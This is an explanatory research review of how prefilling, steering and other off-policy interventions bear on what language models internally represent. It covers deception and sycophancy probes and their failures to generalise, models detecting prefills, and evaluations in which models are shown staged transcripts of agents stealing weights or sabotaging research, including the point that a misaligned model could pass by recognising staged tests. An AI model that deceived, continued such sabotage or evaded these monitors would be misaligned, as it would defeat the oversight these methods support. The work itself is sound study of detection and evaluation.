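# Off-policy interventions as evidence about what a language model internally represents

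## On-policy and off-policy evidence, and what each is meant to show

Much of what researchers know about the inside of a language model comes from intervening on it. They write the first words of its answer, stop its reasoning halfway, rewrite a sentence it has already produced or alter the numbers it computes, and then watch what follows. An intervention is *off-policy* when it puts the model in a position it would be unlikely to reach by itself, and *on-policy* when the model could well have got there unaided. Interpretability researchers use such interventions to find where a network holds a piece of information and what that information does. Safety evaluators use them to test conduct that seldom turns up unprompted, such as sabotage or deceit. Both groups learn how the model responds to an artificial position, but that response may not reflect how the model ordinarily runs.

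In a hypothetical case, a model receives a multiple-choice question along with the remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. It answers B without mentioning the professor. A researcher then writes "I chose B because" into the model's side of the conversation, and the model continues with "the professor recommended it". The continuation could reveal the model's real reason, or it could just be the most natural way to finish the researcher's sentence when the prompt mentions a professor.

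### How a model generates text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) describes this loop in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the *policy* is the probability distribution from which that choice comes. Since each step depends on the ones before it, the step probabilities multiply, and the policy gives a probability to any whole output. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens, y₁ to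 yₙ:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A rollout is one complete output sampled in this way. A hundred runs on the same prompt may give a hundred different rollouts, so a single rollout is weak evidence about the policy that produced it.

A language model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, at every layer and token position as it turns input tokens into output probabilities. These vectors are its *activations*. Its *ordinary state* is the activations it has in normal use, when it runs on its own outputs with nothing inserted or altered. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them.

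Many models also write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer. This text is distinct from the activations, though the name makes the two easy to confuse. The model generates it token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for everything that comes later. A researcher can therefore intervene on either the text or the activations.

| Tool | What the researcher changes | What the researcher reads off | Distance from ordinary running |
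|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Writes part of the model's own turn | The continuation | Anything from none to very far, depending on the text |
| Truncation | Cuts the chain of thought at a chosen point | What the model does with only the reasoning up to there | The text is the model's own; the early stop is not |
| Forced answer | Cuts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once | The answer at that point | Greater the less the model was ready to stop |
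| Editing | Inserts, deletes or replaces sentences in the reasoning | Changes in later reasoning and in the answer | Depends on how well the new text fits its place |
| Resampling | Nothing before the chosen point; the model writes on from there many times | The distribution of outcomes | Very small |
| Activation patching | Replaces some activations in one run with those from another | Changes in the output | Each part is natural; the combination may not be |
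| Steering | Adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs | Changes in behaviour | Usually far, and farther with a stronger vector |

A single experiment can combine truncation, prefilling and resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) truncated a chain of thought that a model had written with a hint in its prompt, moved the truncated text under a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Prefills also vary in length. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning cut off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a whole fabricated earlier turn. For interventions on the vectors, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies a common and often untested assumption that the altered states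 fall within the distribution of activations that ordinary inputs produce.

### On-policy as a matter of degree

The two terms come from model training, where they make a yes-or-no distinction about the origin of text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls learning off-policy when the model learns from text that its current policy did not generate, whether the text comes from human experts, another model or an earlier version of the same one. Macar and colleagues, who compared edited reasoning with resampled reasoning, use plausibility instead. They consider an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before. Sentences written by a person, or by the same model in a different context, are normally off-policy by this standard. The argument from identical tokens, below, explains why plausibility is the better criterion for evidence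 about internal states.

Plausibility does not sharply separate a model's own responses from text written elsewhere. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to their own responses and to outside responses for 2,000 prompts. The model's own response was more probable in 84.3 to 96.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the outside response was at least as probable.

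Whether text is plausible also depends on what comes before it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took the opening "Haggis is" from a model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, where it is on-policy. They placed the same words after the request "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", where they are off-policy because the model would probably have picked another food. Similarly, "I chose B because" is an ordinary opening after a user asks for a reason, but an odd one after a user demands a single letter.

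The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before seeing it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose a researcher inserts a twelve-token sentence that starts "I chose B because". If the model gave each token a probability of 0.6, each has a surprisal of 0.51 nats, and the sentence has a probability of 0.6¹², or about 0.0022. If the researcher instead words the sentence so strangely that each token gets a probability of only 0.02, surprisal rises to 3.9 nats per token, and the probability of the sentence falls to about 4 in 10²¹.

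A text's total probability is a poor test of whether it is off-policy, because it shrinks with length. A natural passage with a probability of 0.6 per token has a total probability of 4 in 10²¹ after 92 tokens, and roughly 1 in 10²²² after 1,000. That test would make every long answer off-policy for the model that wrote it. Per-token surprisal avoids this problem because it does not grow with length. It still needs a standard of comparison, and the *entropy* of the next-token distribution provides one. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and it equals the expected surprisal of a token drawn from it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the per-token surprisal of a long text sampled from a model converges to the average entropy of the distributions it was drawn from. Texts whose per-token surprisal is close to this average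 form the model's "typical set", a vanishingly small part of all grammatical text.

A token's surprisal S should therefore be compared with the entropy H at that point. G. and Lindsey use the ratio (S − H)/H, the relative excess surprise. If the average entropy around the inserted sentence is 0.5 nats, the natural wording scores about 0.02 and the strange one about 6.8. But entropy varies widely. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, G. and Lindsey measured a median of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. A surprisal of 0.51 nats is unremarkable in the web text but fairly high for most positions in the chat answers, so no fixed surprisal threshold works for all models and settings.

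A passage can have the average surprisal expected of a model's own text and still contain a token the model would almost never have written. For example, eleven tokens with probability 0.6 and one with probability one in a million average a modest 1.6 nats per token. Macar and colleagues sampled with a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which make up about the last 5 per cent of probability at each step, so the one-in-a-million token would normally have no chance of appearing. A model's own long texts have typical surprisal, but text by another author may have it too.

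### The argument from identical tokens

Whether inserted text disturbs the internal state depends on how the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, computes its activations. In a model that generates text from left to right, the activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. The random draw that picked a token therefore affects the activations only through the token itself.

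It follows that if a researcher inserts exactly the text that the model would have written, in the same context, the model ends up in the same state, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic. Nothing in the activations could mark the text as inserted. For example, if the model was about to write "I chose B because", a researcher who types those tokens only saves it about four generation steps. Objections to prefilling should therefore concern which text the researcher inserts, not the act of inserting it. G. and Lindsey warn that a model prefilled with desirable reasoning is, from its own perspective, "in an unfamiliar state", but this can be true only to the extent that the reasoning differs from what the model would have produced. Likewise, a model that detects an insertion can only be detecting a mismatch between the inserted text and what it would have written.

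*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The proof treats the activations as a smooth function of the network's parameters and shows that the parameter values at which two prompts produce the same activations have zero volume, so random initialisation misses them and ordinary training does not lead to them. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activations. Changing a single word therefore changes the model's state, but the theorem does not give the size of the change, and the change may not affect anything the researcher cares about. Since every change of text produces a different state, that difference alone is not a strong objection to an experiment.

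There are two practical exceptions, because text that looks identical may be a different input to the model. The first occurs when reasoning is missing. A model may have written "I chose B because" after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. If the evaluator replays the visible sentence without that reasoning, the model processes a different sequence and its internal state differs. Developers of closed models often make this hard to avoid. For example, where a model did not accept prefilled reasoning, Wang and colleagues had to imitate a reasoning block inside the visible answer.

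Formatting causes similar problems. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, had added tags to replayed messages from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that were visible only in the raw requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign of who had written the messages, and its attributions changed substantially when the researchers removed them. A stray space at the end of a prefill can have a similar effect because it can change how the software splits the next word into tokens.

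Steering is a deeper exception, because the model's internal state can differ even when the tokens match. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define steering so that the model computes each activation from the current token and the earlier steered activations, and the researcher then adds the vector again. The transcript does not record these accumulated effects. They continue to influence later tokens if the researcher stops steering but keeps the stored activations, and they are lost if the researcher gives only the transcript to an unsteered copy. Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt can reproduce the steered activations.

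### Three claims that a response may support

The continuation "the professor recommended it" could be taken to support three different claims. The most modest is that the model would name the professor when given the words "I chose B because" to continue. A stronger claim is that the information about the professor was present in the model's ordinary state when it answered B. The strongest is that the ordinary run used this information to arrive at B. Published arguments easily shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs different evidence.

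Taken literally, presence is too easy to establish. If the activations determine the whole text, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, then everything in the prompt is in principle present in the state. Claiming that information is present is therefore informative only if it means that a reasonably simple decoder could extract it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding builds this condition into *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. There, a pattern of activations bears information about a property if a probe can use the pattern to predict the property on inputs the probe has not seen. To study what the network does with the information, Harding suggests considering only probes that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network, for instance probes that are linear and no larger than necessary.

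A model's completion of a prefilled sentence is weaker evidence of what it already represented than a probe on the undisturbed run. After "I chose B because", the model can look back at the prompt, find the mention of the professor, and construct a reason that no earlier activation contained in usable form. G. and Lindsey observed something like this. They asked a Llama model whether someone had prefilled its answer, and could reverse its verdict by overwriting the stored activations for the user's prompt after the answer was complete. The model evidently computed its verdict when asked, instead of retrieving one it had formed while answering.

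To show that a system uses information about a property, one has to remove that information. Harding's test is to intervene on the activations so that they carry less information about the property but are otherwise unchanged. If performance then gets worse, the system was using the information. Leaving the activations otherwise unchanged is the harder part, because the same vector carries information about many properties at once. In the example, a cruder method that stays on-policy is to delete the professor's remark from the prompt and rerun the question many times. Macar and colleagues used this method to select their material. They ran each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 problems in which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. Such a difference shows that the answer depends on the hint, but not which activations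 are responsible.

Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong, so that it can explain a system's errors as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that requirement and objects that tying each representation to a particular task makes Harding's account less general. For off-policy evidence, tying representations to tasks is an advantage, because choosing an answer and explaining a choice are different tasks, and a vector that the model relies on for the explanation may have played no part in the choice.

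Neuroscientists draw the same distinctions. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* argues that neural activity can carry information about a task without contributing to it in proportion. Artificial stimulation is the classic way to go beyond correlation. In experiments by Salzman and colleagues, reviewed in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Electrically stimulating neurons that respond to one direction of motion shifted the monkeys' judgements towards that direction. Because the monkeys were watching real dots at the time, the stimulation added to natural activity rather than replacing it. Even so, *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* points out that stimulation tests whether activity is sufficient for a perception, and only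 inactivation tests whether it is necessary. Likewise, if inserting a sentence changes a model's answer from A to B, that sentence is enough to produce B, but the model may reach B by itself without any such thought.

*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* also warns that a perturbation may force the brain into a state that never occurs naturally, though it notes that artificial laboratory images raise much the same doubt. One response is to aim for perturbations that resemble the circuit's natural activity, which *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* calls "within-manifold". *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests dividing perturbations into "on-dynamics" and "off-dynamics". This boundary is blurred, like the one between on-policy and off-policy, because an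 experimenter may induce natural-looking spikes and some spontaneous spikes are atypical by chance.

A prefill can directly test the modest claim about what the model would do in a certain state, because it puts the model in that state and lets the researcher observe the result. How much the result matters depends on whether anything outside the experiment will put the model in the same state, as an attacker who can prefill answers will. Someone who can only type prompts cannot put the model in a steered state, which is why Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as proof that a prompt could do the same.

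Extending the modest claim to behaviour in normal use requires a further step. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) gives a bound for the related case in which evaluators score a model on fixed responses instead of its own. The risks measured in these two ways differ by at most 2 × L × TV, where L is the largest possible loss and TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions of text to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With losses between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.1. The same inequality covers inserted openings if the loss is the average harm in what the model writes next, but it is uninformative for a single fixed sentence. Even the natural twelve-token sentence, with its probability of 0.0022, lies at a distance of 0.998 from the model's full range of openings. The bound is then almost 2, although two such risks can never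 differ by more than 1. A useful guarantee requires inserting many openings, drawn from a distribution close to the model's own.

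## How a model processes text it did not write

If inserted text affects a model only through its words, the effect should depend on how those words differ from what the model would have written. G. and Lindsey measured this effect by having language models read each other's answers. At every token, they recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next.

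The hypothesis starts from how developers train models. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text by other writers, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, or chat assistant, and usually trains only the assistant's side of the conversation. An instruct model in use reads its own output at every step, so it could benefit from treating that output differently from other text.

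### Entropy on a model's own answers and on others'

The main experiment used five instruct models from different families: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?" and "How do I make a good cup of coffee?". G. and Lindsey then gave each model all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn and averaged its entropy per token.

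Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's result can't be explained simply by its prose being more predictable to every model. In a separate test, Llama's entropy was still lowest on its own answers when the answers were placed in the user's turn or given without chat formatting, though the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all the answers, whoever had written them. However, the "own" answers in that test came from the instruct version, which weakens this evidence. A later experiment, described below, tested an OLMo-3 base model on text it had generated itself and also found no gap.

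Across eleven instruct models, the advantage for a model's own text, measured as lower entropy, grew with model size. It was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters, where entropy on own text was sometimes slightly higher, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which states that on-policy entropy is three to four times lower than off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes". The body of the paper does not specify which comparison gives that ratio.

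| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat answers and on web text | Author, format and type of text | Medians of 0.02 and 1.74 nats, a ratio of 87 |
| Assistant's and user's turns in simulated conversations, five models | Author and role | Lower in the assistant's turns |
| Own and other models' answers, about 70B | Author | Gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats |
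| Own and other models' answers, about 2B | Author | No gap, or a slight reversal |

Entropy cannot be three or four times higher on other models' answers than on a model's own at every size, because the smallest models show no gap. At 70 billion parameters, the gap is 0.1 to 0.4 nats, which would give that ratio only if entropy on the model's own text were between about 0.03 and 0.2 nats. The ratio could also come from the simulated conversations, but a small Qwen model wrote the user's turns there, so both the author and the role changed. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats is the most relevant figure for judging a prefill, because it comes from a comparison in which only the author of the answer changes.

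### How the effect develops in training

OLMo-3's developers released copies of the 32B model from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could compare each copy's entropy on its own output with its entropy on other models' answers. The base model showed no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text only in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere, its entropy was higher on its own text than on other models' text.

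The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the better of two answers. After this stage, the gap appeared in all three formats. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards then widened the gap, mostly outside the assistant's turn. Since fine-tuning and DPO are off-policy methods, a model can evidently acquire the effect without training on its own fresh output.

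All five models were still most confident on their own text when they played a pirate or a scientist instead of the default assistant. Llama's entropy was lowest when it read text in the same character it had used to write that text, and lowest of all when that character was the default assistant. An evaluator who changes the system prompt before replaying a model's answer therefore changes how the model processes that answer.

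### From surprisal to entropy

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprisal. When a model reads a token, it has already computed that token's probability at the previous position. They propose that the model internally represents how surprising the token was, and that this representation raises or lowers the entropy of its next prediction. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so entropy stays lower than when it reads another writer's text.

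To test the first link in this chain, they took a context in which the next-token distribution had entropy H, appended one token with surprisal S, and measured the new entropy H′. They repeated this for tokens at 20 different ranks in the distribution. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar for an instruct model in chat format, the same model reading web text, and a base model reading web text. The intercept β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat format. Suppose a is 0.3, H is 0.5 nats, and β is −0.2 in chat and zero on web text. A token exactly as surprising as expected then leaves entropy at 0.5 nats on web text but lowers it to 0.4 in chat. A token with surprisal 1.5 nats raises entropy to 0.8 on web text and 0.7 in chat.

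The base model thus reacts to surprising tokens much as the instruct model does. In chat format, though, entropy falls even when the text is only as predictable as expected. The chat measurements came from the start of the assistant's answer, where the first word alone may narrow down much of what follows. This drop in entropy, the negative intercept, may therefore be weaker later in the answer.

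The process can reinforce itself, because lower entropy makes the next token less surprising on average. G. and Lindsey saw this in the base model when they lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely to be drawn. Entropy fell over the course of the text at lower temperatures but stayed roughly flat at the normal one.

To test whether Llama's internal representation of surprisal affects its output entropy, G. and Lindsey grouped the model's activations by the surprisal of the incoming token and averaged each group. They then steered the model towards these averages in layers 0 to 39. Steering towards the high-surprisal averages raised output entropy, and steering towards the low-surprisal ones reduced it. This is causal evidence that the representation affects entropy, although G. and Lindsey do not know how it does so or what else contributes.

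The overall effect has been called implicit self-recognition, but the mechanism doesn't require a sense of authorship. A model also has low entropy on text it has memorised, whoever wrote it. Low entropy on a prefill therefore shows that the model finds the text predictable, which an evaluator would want, but not that the model takes the text to be its own.

### Prefills that conflict with a planned topic

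A prefill can also be surprising because of its subject. G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts, each with an open request ("Think of a food") and a specific one ("Describe haggis"). They gave each open request to an instruct model and a base model 50 times. In all eight domains, the instruct model returned to a single topic far more often than the base model did, so it had in effect narrowed down its topic before writing the first word.

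They then prefilled the answers to both requests with the same opening, such as "Haggis is". For the instruct model, average entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher after the open request in every domain. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the section heading, figure caption and discussion all match the result given here.) The base model showed the reverse, probably because naming any topic narrows down an otherwise open answer.

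The average covers hundreds of tokens that the model generated freely after the prefill. A researcher who inserts three words and treats everything after them as natural output may be studying a less confident model than the one users interact with.

### Encodings that change direction or have no effect

A linear probe reads a property along one direction in activation space. It will fail on inserted text if the model encodes the property along a different direction there. G. and Lindsey compared the directions for eight quantities related to entropy and surprisal. They used the cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

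When the base and instruct versions of Llama processed the same web text, seven of the eight cosines between their directions at layer 21 were between 0.33 and 0.74. When the base model processed web text and the instruct model processed its own chat answers, all eight cosines were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. Post-training therefore left the directions for web text mostly in place, but the instruct model used different directions for its own chat text.

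That comparison also changed the format and type of text. In a control, the same instruct model read conversations in the same chat format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B. The subspaces were still nearly as orthogonal. This is the most troubling result for anyone who trains probes on inserted text. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the direction the model uses on its own text, a change of one unit along the model's direction moves the probe's reading by only 0.05.

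G. and Lindsey give no figures for the control, however, and text from a 3-billion-parameter model differs from text from a 70-billion-parameter one in many ways besides authorship. It is also unclear how well the encodings keep their shape when they change direction. The main text reports 0.2 to 0.5 on a similarity score that ignores rotation, while an appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at layer 21. These results concern only entropy and surprisal, and whether encodings of deception or sycophancy rotate in the same way would have to be tested separately.

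Some of the encodings are also easy to read but have little influence on the output. G. and Lindsey steered Llama along the direction that encodes the entropy of its own next-token distribution, towards targets between 0 and 0.93 nats. If that direction controlled entropy, the output entropy should have moved by about the same amount, but it moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Steering along the surprisal direction did shift entropy by roughly the expected amount, though it covered more layers (0 to 39, against 4 to 20), so the two tests are not evenly matched. G. and Lindsey describe many of their encodings as non-causal but report detailed figures only for the entropy encoding, which is a clear example of Harding's distinction between information that activations carry and information that the network uses.

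### Explicit reports of prefilling

Instruct models can sometimes report that someone prefilled their answer. The evidence suggests that this ability rests on something other than surprisal. G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50 per cent chance of a prefill and asked it to answer the question, analyse its own answer and say whether it had been prefilled.

They then intervened on the cache of keys and values, the vectors that a transformer stores for each token and uses when processing later ones. In one version, the model chose a food itself and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers replaced the cached vectors for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", so that the stored request no longer matched the answer. In all eight domains, the model then falsely reported a prefill for at least one timing of the replacement.

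The reverse intervention started from a real prefill. In five domains, the model reliably detected short prefills, giving the "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers made the cached request match the prefilled topic, the probability dropped below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. The intervention worked even on a finished answer, because the model compares the answer with the request only when asked.

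To test whether surprisal was involved, they split the change in activations caused by the replacement into a part inside the subspace that encodes entropy and surprisal and a part outside it. The part outside reproduced the whole effect on the verdict, while the part inside had no effect. This rules out the possibility that the replacement acted through the surprisal encoding they had found, but it does little to show how the replacement did act, because almost all of the activation space lies outside that subspace.

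Earlier work fits this separation. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version of Llama3-8b could distinguish its own outputs from human writing while the base version could not, and they identified a vector linked to those judgements. G. and Lindsey report that a text's predictability was a poor guide to that model's answers about who wrote it.

A model's denial that its answer was prefilled is weak evidence that the prefill did not affect its processing. The reasons a model gives for its verdict may also not reflect how it reached that verdict. In one example, Llama justified a correct verdict by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone", but the patching experiments changed verdicts by changing how well the request matched the topic.

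### Probes trained on scripted text

Many probes for deception and sycophancy are trained on text that the model did not write. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, adopted a common design from the evaluation group Apollo Research. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt describing it as either honest or deceptive, then inserted into its answer a true statement with the last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe uses only the activations on these words. Since the words are the same in both conditions, any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt.

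Their sycophancy data used a different kind of script. In one example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the inserted reply either agrees or says it is in Kyrgyzstan. In 29 per cent of the honest examples, the professor is right and the reply agrees, so that the probe does not merely learn to detect agreement.

A probe trained on such tidy pairs may learn to detect the scripted wording instead of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6 per cent of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of contrasting instructions. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1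 is perfect.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers that models had generated themselves. The models answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther. In this on-policy test, a probe can succeed by recognising the character's system prompt, because every false answer follows one. The researchers therefore also inserted both the true and false answers under the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

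| What the probe learned from | On-policy answers | Both answers under the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True facts inserted after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed honesty or deception | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false facts inserted in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |
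| New probe: inserted facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The off-policy test is more demanding because it removes a clue that the on-policy test leaves in. It also reverses the usual pattern in which true statements are more likely than false ones, since a flat-earther is unlikely to say the Earth is round. To examine this reversal separately, von Klinski and colleagues used worked examples that rewarded wrong answers until the model assigned higher probability to false answers than to true ones. The score of the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell to 0.399, apparently because the probe had partly learned to track how likely the text was. This may be related to the surprisal encoding that G. and Lindsey found, though neither study tested the connection.

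The best probe in the table was trained only on inserted answers. It succeeded because its training data included false answers that followed the instructions and were far more likely than the true ones, so the probe could not use likelihood or compliance as a proxy for truth. Off-policy data made this possible because the model would almost never have written the true answers in that setting. The probe's perfect scores on the tests for these confounders are less impressive because the researchers built the training data with them in mind.

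### Moving from scripted lies to the model's own

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared scripted training data with model-written training data. The scripted data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 scenarios with ready-made truthful and deceptive replies. For the model-written data, they had Llama models write both kinds of reply, using prompts that encouraged deception and a second model to check the results. They trained a linear probe on each set and applied each probe to both sets.

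A probe trained on scripted replies did badly on replies the model wrote itself. For the 8B model, when set to catch nearly all lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies as deceptive. But a probe trained on the model's own text also did worse on scripted replies, especially at 70B, and the highest AUROC came from training and testing on scripted text, so the main problem was the mismatch between the training text and the text the probe was used on. The researchers also scaled the activations and penalised large weights differently between probes, so the choice of text may not explain the whole difference.

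Neither probe was good at catching lies that the model told without being asked to. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often each probe scored a deceptive reply above the truthful reply to the same scenario. For instructed lies, the rate was 0.90 to 1.00. For spontaneous lies, the probe trained on scripted text scored 0.54 at 8B and 0.53 at 70B, while the one trained on the models' own text scored 0.61 and 0.72. On-policy data therefore helped somewhat, but much less than expected from the near-perfect results on instructed lies. Part of the failure may be due to the labels, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did.

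*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better transfer on Llama-3.1-70B. The model wrote all the replies, and Luikham ran them through it again to collect activations. The prompts either ordered deception or merely gave the model a reason for it. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98.0 per cent balanced accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3 per cent on spontaneous deception, compared with 93.4 per cent for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception. The cosine similarity between the spontaneous and instructed directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish types of deception did much worse, recognising only 16.4 per cent of spontaneous fabrications.

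Luikham also found the reverse of G. and Lindsey's readable but inert encoding. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could barely predict spontaneous deception, with 53.0 per cent accuracy, but directions taken from that position were the most effective for steering the model towards or away from deceiving. A probe's failure at a position therefore doesn't show that the position is unimportant to the behaviour.

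A probe for deception can succeed even when the model it reads is not lying. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Google's Gemini acting as an agent through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had not deceived anyone, so the probe must have been reading GLM's representation of Gemini's conduct. Despite the high AUROC, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive records at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

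For sycophancy, a probe's ranking of examples often transfers better than its threshold. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a probe trained on cases in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It transferred to new questions, new wording and a new dataset. Under other forms of influence, its accuracy at the original threshold fell to chance, but its ranking of responses stayed well above chance. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) suggests a possible reason. The persona prompts used in training shifted all the activations by a large constant amount, and applying the probe to scenarios without personas required standardising each set of data separately. Such a shift can make a threshold inaccurate without changing the ranking. Correcting for it requires examples from the new setting, but they need not be labelled.

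On-policy training data does not remove these problems. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples by pressuring models to contradict beliefs they had stated in a neutral setting. To detect the lies, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models rather than fitting probes. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Detectors transferred better between lies that were superficially similar. Those trained on one sycophancy setting worked reasonably well on others, while those trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play.

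## Prefilled turns, and whether the model notices them

Evaluators prefill a model's turn because the conduct they want to study is rare, which is also why probe builders script lies. If a model sabotages its work once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a one in ten chance of containing at least one case. An evaluator who wants to know what the model does halfway through sabotage would need hundreds of cases. It is much easier to write the first half and let the model continue. But the model may treat the inserted half differently from its own work, and may even be able to tell that someone inserted it.

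### What evaluators use prefills for

A *misalignment-continuation evaluation* gives a model a transcript in which it seems to have begun serious misconduct, and tests whether it continues. Wang and colleagues ran one with 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents stealing model weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 rated them realistic enough. The researchers cut each transcript just before an incriminating message in its last quarter and had the tested model write the next message. A grader recorded whether that message continued the misconduct and whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

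GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94 per cent of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58 per cent. Admissions were rarer, at about 48 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and fewer than 10 per cent for most models. Kirk and colleagues later built a similar test, described in *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research* (2026).

A misaligned model could pass this test reliably only by telling staged histories from real ones, which is both the argument for the design and its weakness. Newer models may do better because they are more inclined to return to good conduct, which the test is meant to measure, or because they are better at recognising misconduct. Wang and colleagues point out that the models may also have recognised the prefill or the test itself.

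*Transcript replay* uses real conversations instead of invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how common each would be after release. In the 13 cases where the rate of a category of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would persist.

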